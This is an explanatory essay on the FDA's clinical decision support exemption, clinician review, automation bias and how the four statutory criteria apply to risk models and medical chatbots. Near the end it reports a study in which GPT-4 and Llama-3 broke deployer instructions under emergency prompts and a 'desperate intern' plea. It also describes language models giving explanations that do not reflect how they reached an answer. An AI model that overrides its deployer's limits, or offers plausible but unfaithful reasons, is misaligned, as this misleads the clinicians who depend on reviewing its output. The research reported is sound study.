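# Whether a human able to review the output justifies lighter AI oversight

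## The exemption and the reasoning behind it

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's illness. Examples include warnings about drug interactions, reminders that a patient is due for a mammogram, ready-made sets of orders for a common condition, and programs that propose a diagnosis. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some of this software as medical devices. The CDS exemption, Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, excludes software from the definition of a device if the clinician can check its advice before acting on it and the software meets three other requirements.

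Suppose two doctors in different hospitals have similar patients who probably have a bacterial infection. Each doctor's software recommends the same antibiotic, and each must decide whether to sign the order. The first program chose the drug from the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The second program used the same information but also analyzed spectroscopy data, which measure how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose the infection. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), compares these two kinds of program. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against the first kind. The second stays under FDA oversight, and its maker would normally need the agency's permission to sell it.

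The unreviewed program in this example is not legally exempt. The FDA reads the exemption as covering programs that offer options, and this one names a single drug, so it is still a device. It goes unreviewed because of enforcement discretion, an agency's stated choice not to enforce a requirement that still applies. A program that gives the doctor a guideline-based list of tests and treatments for an adult with pneumonia symptoms can be exempt, according to the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The distinction makes no difference to the two doctors, but it matters to the makers because the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion if it sees a need, as Gonzalez and Newberger, two lawyers who write about device regulation, pointed out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026).

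### What a device maker owes the FDA

A program that meets the legal definition of a device is regulated as one, just as a scanner or a pacemaker is. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* lists the requirements. Devices fall into Class I, II or III, and regulatory control increases from Class I to Class III. Most Class I devices can be sold without prior FDA review. Most Class II devices need a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Most Class III devices, which carry a significant risk of illness or injury, need premarket approval, and the maker must submit clinical data to get it.

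Premarket review, the FDA's examination of a device's safety and effectiveness before sale, is therefore not uniform. In a 510(k), the FDA compares a new product's performance with an older one's. The maker usually does not have to supply clinical data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)*, a summary for Congress of the law that created the exemption. The reviewed antibiotic program may have reached the market because it performs much like a predecessor. The two programs do face different oversight, but the difference is not necessarily between a clinical trial and no checks at all.

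Other duties last as long as the product is on sale. The maker must register with the FDA, list the product, follow labeling rules and run a quality management system that governs how it designs and services the product. FDA inspectors can examine this system, and since February 2, 2026 the rules for it have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. The maker must also report certain malfunctions and any incident in which the product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury.

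The maker of an exempt program does not have to show the FDA that it works, keep a quality system that meets the agency's standard, or report harm to patients. Without required harm reports, it is hard to learn how much the other missing duties matter. Congress ordered a report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software. In the fourth, the FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024), agency staff found more benefits than risks but acknowledged that harms may be underrepresented because nobody has to report them.

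They listed three adverse event reports for CDS over two years. One tool failed to warn of some drug allergies because it did not map certain allergy codes properly. A program that checks medication orders sent the wrong drug identifier, which made the check unreliable. Another gave no warning when a clinician scanned a drug whose release form, extended or immediate, did not match the order. None of the three errors harmed a patient, and three reports are far too few to show how often such software fails. But in two of them the software failed to give a warning, so the clinician had no warning to review.

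### How Congress came to write it

The FDA had long regulated clinical decision support (CDS) software that met the definition of a device, but developers had little guidance on the limits of its oversight. In September 2013 it published guidance on mobile medical apps and promised to focus on those that could endanger a patient if they malfunctioned. In April 2014 the FDA and two other agencies issued a report on health information technology, still listed on the FDA's *Digital Health Reports* page, that described CDS as a variety of tools, from alerts to diagnostic support. In February 2015 the FDA updated its app guidance to distinguish apps that were not devices, apps that might be devices but that it did not intend to oversee, and apps that it did intend to oversee. The Congressional Research Service noted that the updated guidance still did not address CDS.

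Congress was meanwhile working on a much larger bill about medical research and the approval of drugs and devices. The House passed its version, H.R. 6, in July 2015 by 344 votes to 77, after hearings and roundtables that began in spring 2014 and touched on digital health care among many other topics. The Senate's health committee approved a package of 19 bipartisan bills between February and April 2016. Both efforts fed into the *21st Century Cures Act* (2016), which the House passed on November 30, 2016 by 392 to 26 and the Senate on December 7 by 94 to 5. President Obama signed it on December 13. The software provision, section 3060, takes up only a few pages of a law that also covers subjects as varied as opioid grants and Medicare savings, so the lopsided votes are poor evidence of what most members thought about doctors and software, or whether they considered the subject at all.

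Congress did let the FDA return exempt CDS to the device rules if the agency finds that use of the software "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences", publishes its evidence and takes public comment for at least 30 days. In making that finding, the FDA must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether a clinician has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. The drafters evidently saw that clinicians might not have that opportunity. But the FDA needs evidence to use this power, and the makers of exempt software don't have to send it any.

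### The argument in steps

The statute contains a rule and no essay in its defense. The reasoning that would justify the rule goes like this:

1. The clinician can check the advice, because the software lets her see what it rests on.
2. Being trained, she will check it, and she will decide on her own judgment.
3. Her check stops most of the wrong advice before it harms a patient.
4. FDA review before sale would therefore prevent little further harm, and it would cost time and money.

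Only the claim that the clinician can check the output became a legal condition, and the statutory test for it is what the maker intends the software to do. No one has to show that clinicians actually check the output or catch any errors.

Yet the conclusion depends on the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The reviewer is the professional who sees the output and makes the final decision. If a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, wrong advice gets past the reviewer in *e* × (1 − *c*) of all cases. If FDA review would have lowered the error rate to *e′*, the gain to patients would have been (*e* − *e′*) × (1 − *c*), which shrinks toward zero as the catch rate approaches one.

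In a hypothetical example, a program gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and FDA review would have reduced the 50 to 20. If clinicians catch 90% of errors, FDA review would spare three patients from wrong advice. If they catch 40%, it would spare eighteen. Clinicians' review is therefore a substitute for the FDA's, but we can only know how good a substitute by measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

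Rejecting advice also has a downside, because some of the rejected advice is correct. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but get no benefit from the software. The wrong-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. At a rate of 10%, the reviewer would reject 95 of the same program's 950 correct recommendations.

The arithmetic also depends on reviewers catching the errors FDA review would have removed as readily as they catch any others. They may not, because a doctor sees one patient at a time. If a program underestimates the danger to patients over eighty, each recommendation may look reasonable to her, even though a table of results by age would show the fault at once. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending that makers describe their validation studies to clinicians. The doctor then has the regulator's material, but she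 may have little time to study it while patients are waiting.

### The case for the exemption

Defenders of the exemption can point out that doctors already take advice from sources the FDA doesn't review. A doctor who is unsure about an antibiotic opens a textbook, looks up a guideline or asks an infectious disease specialist. Textbooks go out of date and specialists misremember, but doctors are trusted to weigh what they read and hear. If a program finds the same guideline faster and matches it to the patient's chart, defenders see little reason for a federal regulator to get involved. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, made a similar argument in a letter to the agency, *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026). It wrote that software recommendations "ultimately are only one of many inputs", alongside the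 clinician's own judgment.

The next part of the case concerns the limits of the FDA's powers. The FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine, and the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars it from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient. States license and discipline doctors, and patients can sue them for malpractice. On this view, software that informs a doctor's decision belongs to medical practice, where the doctor is already accountable for the result. The American Hospital Association accepts that the FDA should keep its authority over software that replaces a clinician's decision, but it doesn't want the agency to regulate software that supports one.

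The defenders' most practical point is that a tool cannot prevent errors while it waits for clearance, and that a small developer may never apply. The FDA's 2024 report provides some evidence that these tools help. One study of an outpatient antibiotic order set with built-in decision support found fewer decision-making errors and closer adherence to prescribing guidelines. In another, the odds of a high-dose opioid prescription were 38% lower with a tool that warned doctors about risky orders than with educational material for patients. In an 11-hospital system, notifications about *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection, cut test orders by 27.3%.

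These results deserve some weight, but FDA staff included studies regardless of how rigorous they were, and several measured what doctors ordered rather than how patients fared. Most of the tools also applied a published rule to a patient's record, such as a dose threshold or a reminder about a recent test, which a doctor can check in seconds. Evidence that such tools help does not automatically apply to a model that weighs dozens of variables and returns a treatment plan.

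When the FDA loosened its CDS guidance in January 2026, Commissioner Marty Makary said that he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation" and "promote innovation to keep America first", according to a law firm's advisory, Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). He told a television interviewer that companies whose product is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation, as quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He was talking about wearables, but the CDS exemption rests on a similar idea, that informing a decision is different from making one. Makary also stressed monitoring products after they reach the market, but the duty to report injuries does not cover exempt software, which weakens the case for accepting less review beforehand in exchange for monitoring.

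Some defenders of the exemption thought the FDA had been narrowing what Congress granted. The law firm Covington recalled that critics of the agency's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, said it imposed conditions that had little basis in the statute and held back useful software. Covington did not consider the 2026 revision a fundamental deregulatory shift. It also noted that the FDA had announced the revision as a step for AI but did not explain in it how AI products could meet the criteria.

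Industry has since applied the argument to generative AI, meaning models that compose new text or other content. In an October 2026 letter, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to good tools, discourage investment and let competitors take the lead from the United States. It asked the FDA not to apply the term "device" to software outside the statutory definition. For products that meet the definition, the Chamber supported an FDA proposal to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

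The exemption already considers independence, but as a yes-or-no test rather than a scale. It mostly leaves out consequence. The American Hospital Association calls exempt CDS "low-risk", but none of the four criteria measures how severe an error could be. The FDA's examples of software that can be exempt include a program that lists chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer, and a wrong entry on that list could kill the patient. The program is low-risk only if the oncologist catches the wrong entry, so calling it low-risk assumes that the review works.

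The comparison with textbooks weakens at the same point. A textbook gives every clinician the same page and leaves her to apply it to her patient, and she may notice as she does that it doesn't fit. Software applies the information for her. A colleague also gives a conclusion about her particular patient, but he can explain his reasoning when she asks, and he can lose his license. The comparison suits programs that retrieve a guideline much better than programs that calculate a risk. Gonzalez and Newberger take a similar position. They agree that the FDA's oversight of low-risk software has at times been overly conservative, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated the software that produces them.

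### What has to be true of the reviewer

Three terms describe ways that human review can fail or appear to fail. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The override rate is the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians dismiss or decline to follow. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with automation. The FDA accepts that automation bias is real. Faruq and Deoras told their audience that it increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information.

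The argument holds only if the clinician has information that bears on whether the recommendation is right for this patient, and enough time to use it. She must notice errors despite automation bias and override the software selectively, since a high override rate may come from careful readers or from people who have stopped reading. Her judgment must be good enough to correct the software, and must remain so after ten years of working with it. The clinician and the software together should also make fewer errors than either would alone, or the review is wasted effort. Finally, someone must be accountable for the errors that get through, because otherwise neither the software's maker nor the hospital has much reason to give her the time she needs.

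The rates for several of these conditions multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a doctor checks 80% of the wrong recommendations she receives, recognizes the fault in 80% of those she checks, and overrides the software in 90% of the cases where she recognizes it. Although each rate is at least 80%, she overrides only about 58% of the wrong recommendations.

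## The four criteria a program must meet

Congress set no minimum for any of these rates. It made the exemption depend on four criteria, and a program must meet all of them. The statute, printed in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*, runs them together in one long sentence. Taken apart, they require that the maker intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body;
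2. to display, analyze or print medical information, whether about one patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition;
4. to enable that professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not mean her to "rely primarily on" them when she decides about a patient.

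Criterion 4 carries the argument for the exemption. The other three limit the software to which the argument applies.

The exemption covers a software function, which may be only part of a product. A hospital's record system can contain both an exempt mammogram reminder and a function that reads heart tracings, which counts as a device. The FDA cannot regulate the reminder, but it may consider how the reminder affects the other function. The agency also keeps its authority over any software that meets the legal criteria for Class III, no matter how well a clinician could review it.

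Congress did not define "pattern" or "independently review", so makers rely on FDA guidance, which is not binding but indicates which products the agency means to pursue. The first final version was the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). The agency replaced it on January 6, 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger called unusual for changes of that size. It issued a corrected version on January 29.

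### What goes into the program

Criterion 1 rules out medical images, signals and patterns as inputs. In its current guidance, the FDA counts CT scans, X-rays, pathology slides and photographs of skin as medical images, along with pictures taken for another purpose if the software analyzes them for a medical one. A signal is a raw response, such as the electrochemical reaction that a laboratory instrument uses to calculate a potassium level. A pattern is a series of measurements, such as a heart tracing, a genetic sequence or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.

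Whether software counts as a device can therefore depend on how a clinical fact is presented to it. Software that analyzes a CT scan is a device, but software that analyzes the radiologist's written report may be exempt. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while a stream of glucose readings is a pattern.

It is less clear how many single results make a pattern. In 2026 the FDA added that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not, and it dropped an earlier statement that sampling frequency was an important consideration. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), an article by the law firm Polsinelli in the National Law Review, observed that the new wording does little to clarify where the boundary is. The FDA's examples help somewhat. A program may interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggest several intravenous fluids,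 but one that analyzes hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements fails Criterion 1. A program also fails if it estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of tests for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.

The FDA explains Criterion 1 mostly by pointing out that it has regulated such products as devices for many years. The criterion would be an odd choice if the purpose were to exempt whatever a clinician can check. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software and form her own opinion, but a doctor who receives a ranking of treatments drawn from thousands of patient records can't go through the records and must depend on what the maker tells her about them.

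Criterion 2 is more relevant to review. In 2022 the FDA limited the patient information it covers to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients, and whose relevance they understand. Makers had trouble working out what clinicians normally discuss. The agency now also accepts less familiar information if recognized sources such as textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies support its relevance. General medical information has to be of similar quality, meaning independently verified, supported by evidence and free of material omissions. A doctor who might notice that a blood pressure reading is out of date has almost no chance of judging whether a program gave the right weight to a genetic variant that nobody has shown to matter.

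### What comes out of it

Under Criterion 3, the recommendation must go to a health care professional. The FDA uses the term for anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other authority to administer health care, so the reviewer may be a pharmacist, a dentist, a social worker or a technologist. Software that advises patients or their caregivers is a device, although under other policies the agency does not enforce device requirements for some of it.

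The recommendation must also leave the decision to the professional. According to the FDA, a list of options does this, even if it is ranked, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. Critics, including the law firm King & Spalding in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, said they could not find that condition in the law. The wording of the statute supports them, since a single recommendation is still a recommendation in ordinary English.

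The FDA's reason in 2022 was automation bias. It wrote that a user who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than a user who sees several. Sidley, another law firm, replied in its *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) that Congress could not have thought automation bias disqualifying, because all CDS involves automation. Sidley added that a list padded with unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable. The objection to padding is fair, since a doctor learns little from four diagnoses that the program rates as unlikely. But a list that includes a plausible alternative gives her a reason to look at the chart again.

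The FDA cited only one paper to support its view, from a 2004 aerospace conference. That paper is still its only citation, as Cooley complained in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, and it predates the widespread use of smartphones. Its age matters less than whether experiments with clinicians support the same conclusion.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so software that calculated one failed Criterion 3. The agency deleted that statement in January 2026. It still holds that a program with a single output fails Criterion 3, but it will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria.

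The FDA didn't explain how it would decide that only one option is appropriate. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health, sensibly interprets the guidance to mean that the agency still expects a list of every appropriate option but accepts that some lists have one item. The FDA's own examples don't fit this interpretation well. A patient's risk of heart disease is a number, with no list of alternatives to choose from. Many infections respond to more than one antibiotic, yet the program that names a single drug is among the products the FDA will leave alone. Either the policy is wider than its stated condition, or the FDA is assuming that the antibiotic program names a drug only when there is no alternative.

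The condition also makes the doctor's review harder, because the maker's software determines whether only one option is appropriate. If it wrongly rules out the others, the doctor sees one drug and no sign that there was a choice.

### What the clinician can see

Criterion 4 concerns the information that reaches the reviewer. The FDA recommends that the software or its labeling provide:

- the purpose of the program, the professionals who should use it and the patients it is for;
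- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language description of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach (a pooled analysis of studies, an expert panel or machine learning, for instance), the data behind it and the results of clinical studies that tested it;
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

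The description of the data should let a clinician judge whether people like her patient were in it. The study results should show her where the program performs unevenly or is untested. Most of this is the same for every patient, so she could in principle read it once. Only the last item can alert her to a problem with today's recommendation. It should show her, for example, if the record lacks a kidney test that the program needed.

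Makers may satisfy Criterion 4 in other ways, and the FDA now expects less detail than it did. In 2022 it asked for a summary of the program's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. It also advises makers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the clinician. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the 2022 recommendations "virtually impossible to meet" and welcomed the change on behalf of companies with complex or secret algorithms. The FDA's concern about overload is reasonable, since a busy doctor will not read a long technical description. But a general summary also gives her less information to help her find a fault. Only experiments can show whether either kind of explanation helps.

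Two of the FDA's examples show that a program's exemption can depend on what it discloses. One program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies for patients with the same diagnosis and demographics. It can be exempt because it provides the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and gives the warnings from the drug's labeling. Another program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way, but it is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or give the warnings.

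The depression program may rank treatments just as well as the cancer program. Its maker could make it exempt by adding documents, without improving its recommendations. The cancer program could rank drugs badly and remain exempt as long as it showed its sources.

In a third example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker tells clinicians that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still considers the software a device because the maker's disclosure is too vague. The maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, describe the mix of cases by site, breast density or ethnicity, or tell the clinician which variables most influenced the recommendation. A doctor can't judge from the number of cases alone whether the algorithm suits a patient with dense breasts.

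### Urgent decisions

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet Criterion 4, because disclosure can't help a clinician who has no time to read it. It took the same position in 2022, but at that time it also considered urgency a failure of Criterion 3, reasoning that urgent advice directs the clinician instead of supporting her.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA removed most references to urgency from its interpretation of Criterion 3 and moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. One reference to urgency remained, which Polsinelli's lawyers suspected was an oversight. They appear to have been right, since the revision history in the January 29 version, as transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics, lists only a minor correction on two pages to delete a reference to time-critical decisions. The FDA did not change its examples, and in several of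 them software for urgent situations still fails "Criterion 3 or 4".

The result for makers is the same as before, because software that fails either criterion is a device. But the new arrangement fits the statute better, because advice in an emergency is still a recommendation, even though the user has no chance to check it.

When the FDA moved the passage on automation bias, it kept the definition and the statement that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, but dropped the statement that people are more likely to accept a single answer than one from a list. That statement had been its reason for concern about single-answer programs, and in the same revision the agency stopped enforcing its rules against many of them. It cited no new evidence that the concern was mistaken.

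The FDA has not defined "time-critical" either. The National Law Review pointed this out after the 2022 guidance, and the 2026 version still has no definition, so makers have to work from examples.

### The test applied to the FDA's examples

The agency's most useful examples come in pairs that differ in one respect.

| Program | Deciding criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | 3: single output | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules |
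| Does the same for the next 24 hours | 4: too little time to review | Device under FDA oversight |
| Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | 2: input without accepted support | Device under FDA oversight |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | 3: single output | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules |
| Does the same and analyzes spectroscopy data | 1: signal | Device under FDA oversight |
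| Lists guideline-based options for pneumonia symptoms | None, if it discloses its basis | Exempt |
| Detects sepsis and sounds an alert | 3 and 4: specific output, urgent decision | Device under FDA oversight |

The FDA names the criteria that the sepsis alert fails. For the paired examples it gives only the result, so readers have to infer the deciding criterion from how the FDA interprets each of the four.

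The cardiovascular program uses ordinary facts from the chart, so it meets Criteria 1 and 2. It produces one figure, which fails Criterion 3, but enforcement discretion covers it. If the maker changes the forecast to the next 24 hours, the inputs and the form of the answer stay the same, but the clinician would have to act on a high score at once, before they could look into how the program arrived at it.

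There is a wide gap between the two versions. Another program under enforcement discretion estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. A maker whose software forecasts the next week or month can't tell from these examples whether enforcement discretion would cover it. Gonzalez and Newberger raised the same problem. The FDA also defines time narrowly, by how soon the patient's condition requires a decision, even though a doctor in a crowded clinic may have only a few minutes to spend on a ten-year risk score.

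In the antibiotic example, the second program fails Criterion 1 because it analyzes a signal, the spectroscopy data. The clinician has no less time than with the first program and may receive just as good an explanation, so this is the clearest case in which something other than reviewability decides the outcome.

Sepsis, by contrast, is a life-threatening reaction to infection that software can look for using only lab results and other ordinary medical information. Even if a sepsis alert came with a perfect explanation, the FDA would still regulate the software, because a nurse or doctor has to act before she can weigh that explanation. The agency applies the logic of the exemption strictly and doesn't accept a clinician as a substitute for premarket review when she can't review the output.

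### A test of intent

All of these results depend on what the maker intends. Suppose two hospitals buy the exempt cancer program. Oncologists at one read the study reports and question the rankings, while those at the other order the first drug on the list. The program is exempt at both hospitals because its maker intended to enable review and supplied the means.

Such a rule is reasonable because a maker needs to know before it sells a product whether the product is a device, and it can't control what doctors do afterwards. If legal status depended on their behavior, the same program could be exempt in one ward and regulated in the next. But a maker could show in advance whether typical users are able to review its software. The FDA has written one sentence about this, unchanged since 2022: "In some cases, developers may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether they meet Criterion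 4. The agency doesn't identify the cases or set a passing score. Even a good result might show only that clinicians can find and understand the explanation. To measure how often clinicians catch errors, the maker would have to give them some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

Makers also apply the criteria to their own products, and the FDA provides an online questionnaire to help them. *Step 2* of the questionnaire covers a separate exclusion for administrative software, and a developer's answer there about intended use can lead to the result "likely not a device". Developers who remain unsure can ask the agency, but they don't have to. AgencyIQ's *Clinical Decision Support, AIML and reimbursement questions take center stage*, a report on a digital health law event, summarized the advice as sending an e-mail, then requesting a meeting before submission, and making a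 formal classification request only if necessary. Makers of exempt programs do not register with the FDA, so the agency has no complete list of the programs whose makers decided that they were exempt.

A company that wants to avoid device regulation has an obvious reason to interpret the criteria loosely. But former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb was among those who feared that the 2022 guidance would lead developers to limit what their products could do, to avoid costly and uncertain regulation. A tool that could name the right diagnosis might then offer only a vague list, and the doctor would get worse advice because of a rule meant to protect her judgment.

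### Language models and clinical chatbots

The criteria suit software with a fixed job, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answers whatever the user asks. Its maker can instruct it to stay within the exemption. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether such instructions work.

The researchers used GPT-4 and Llama-3 in versions from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision support tool in an outpatient office, that the FDA had not authorized it, and that it could support a professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. The instructions warned against specific diagnoses and treatments, especially in urgent cases. The researchers then asked for advice about preventive care, and then about an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic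 reaction), stroke or an opioid overdose. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

On preventive care, both models' final answers stayed within the rules, though in four runs Llama-3 started to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in 100% of its responses and Llama-3 in 52%. The overall rates did not change when the experiment was repeated with 48 examples of exempt and regulated software copied from the FDA's guidance.

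They also tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 80% of responses with the short instructions and 68% with the added examples, and Llama-3 did so in 36% and 76%. There were too few responses for the differences between these figures to mean much, but the plea was unnecessary in most cases, since both models had already broken the rule when someone simply described an emergency.

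This experiment supports only limited conclusions. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but their table shows Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, neither of which aspirin treats. A human adviser who knew what to do in a cardiac arrest would also give specific instructions, so the models often broke the rule by giving useful advice. The experiment tested the form of the advice, which falls under Criterion 3, and did not measure whether a clinician could review the basis for it. The models are also more than two years old, and current ones may follow such instructions better.

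The emergency answers would still fall outside the exemption under the 2026 guidance because the decisions are urgent. But such an answer does not make a chatbot a device. The law depends on whether the maker intended or permitted medical use, which Weissman and colleagues deliberately ignored. Most general-purpose models come with a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, which, the researchers explained, is why the FDA does not regulate them.

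Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that health care providers are adopting general chatbots for clinical decisions at a growing rate, and that these models would probably count as devices if companies marketed them for that purpose. A doctor who consults one has the least protection, because the FDA has not reviewed the product and its maker, which says the product isn't for doctors, has no reason to supply the information on patients, data and validation that Criterion 4 would require.

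A disclaimer is harder to rely on when the product is openly about health. Martin and Peile, two Harvard students, argued in *AI in Medicine* (2026) that ChatGPT Health, which serves the public, is an unregulated medical device whose intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. If they are right about the intended use, the CDS exemption doesn't apply, because the user is a patient and the product fails Criterion 3 no matter how well it explains its recommendations.

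Chatbots for doctors are the difficult case. The best known is OpenEvidence, which searches medical journals and answers clinical questions. Two-thirds of American doctors use it, according to the headline of a Swedish business article, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026). The article also reported growing doubts about how reliable the technology is for treatment decisions. In December 2026 the company began offering hospitals free integration with their electronic records, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026).

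OpenEvidence's legal status is uncertain. Hughes calls it a clinical decision support (CDS) platform, while AI for Medical, a product directory, reports that OpenEvidence describes itself as a medical information platform. Neither description settles its status, because only some CDS is exempt and displaying medical information satisfies only Criterion 2. Hardian Health considered it unclear whether such products are devices, exempt CDS or neither, since a user can type in almost anything and get almost anything back. Patients, providers and device companies have sent the FDA hundreds of comments on how it should approach generative AI in medical devices (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

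The same chatbot can meet the criteria on one question and fail them on the next, even if its maker intended it only for literature searches. Suppose a doctor asks it for recent studies on a patient's condition. It matches the patient's details to peer-reviewed literature, which the FDA lists as exempt. She then asks for treatment options and gets a ranked list with sources, which can also be exempt. Next she asks what the patient has, and the program names one disease. That fails Criterion 3, and enforcement discretion applies only if no other diagnosis is reasonable. Finally, a patient collapses, she asks what to do, and the program answers. That use is time-critical, so it fails Criterion 4.

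## Whether the reviewer has the information and the time to check

Criterion 4 assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation has the ability and time to judge it.

The "basis" of a recommendation, in the statute's words, may mean its sources, such as a guideline or a clinical trial, how the maker built and tested the program, or why the program gave this answer for this patient. Each helps a doctor catch different errors. She can open the guideline and find that it is out of date, and she can learn from the maker's test results that the program does badly for a certain group. But if the program used last year's kidney test instead of this week's, she can find that out only from the reasons for this particular answer.

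### What each kind of program can show

A program that matches patients to guidelines can show all of this. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's details fit the criteria for each option, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The reasons it shows are the steps it followed, so a doctor could repeat them by hand. She would have more trouble finding a mistake in how the maker coded the guideline, especially one that removed an option from the list.

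Statistical risk models are harder to check. Many of them add up weighted facts about the patient:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a heart attack, for example. Each *x* is a fact such as age or blood pressure, and each *b* is a weight that the developers estimated from past patients' records. The program can report every term exactly, so a doctor can see that smoking raised this patient's risk more than his blood pressure did. But the terms don't show whether the weight on smoking is right, so she depends on the maker's test results for that.

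Facts about the patient can still help a doctor judge the output. Another of the FDA's examples of exempt software suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. It compares the patient's average with that of similar people and points out days with no data. A doctor who knows that the patient broke his ankle in March can discount the result.

More complex models, such as neural networks, don't produce their output from a short sum that a reviewer could be shown. Developers often add a separate method that estimates which inputs affected the output and displays the result, for instance as a heat map over an X-ray. This estimate can be wrong even when the diagnosis is correct.

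A large language model can cite articles, and the doctor can open them to check that they support the answer. The model's maker can publish test results, but users ask such varied questions that the results may not cover the doctor's. The model can also write a fluent, seemingly full explanation of its answer for this patient, but that explanation may not describe what produced the answer. The model generates its reasons as it generates any other text, by predicting words that fit what came before. If it gives the answer first, it writes reasons to fit that answer. Reasons given before the answer may still leave out something that influenced it.

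*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one model diagnosed skin conditions from photographs and a separate language model, GPT-4V, explained the diagnoses. GPT-4V's reasons could not have produced the diagnoses, because the other model had already made them. In one case the diagnostic model mistook a benign but unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V explained the diagnosis by citing the mismatch between the mole's two halves. The researchers found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs of disease and more often relied on ambiguous ones.

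Whether this matters for Criterion 4 depends on what "basis" means. If it means the process that produced the answer, a language model's prose can't reliably supply it. If it means the evidence that supports the answer, a doctor can judge the argument on its merits, as she would judge a colleague's. The second reading is easier for language models to satisfy, and it fits the statute's emphasis on the doctor's own judgment. But an argument written to fit an answer tends to omit the facts against it, and the doctor needs those facts to recognize a wrong answer.

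### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

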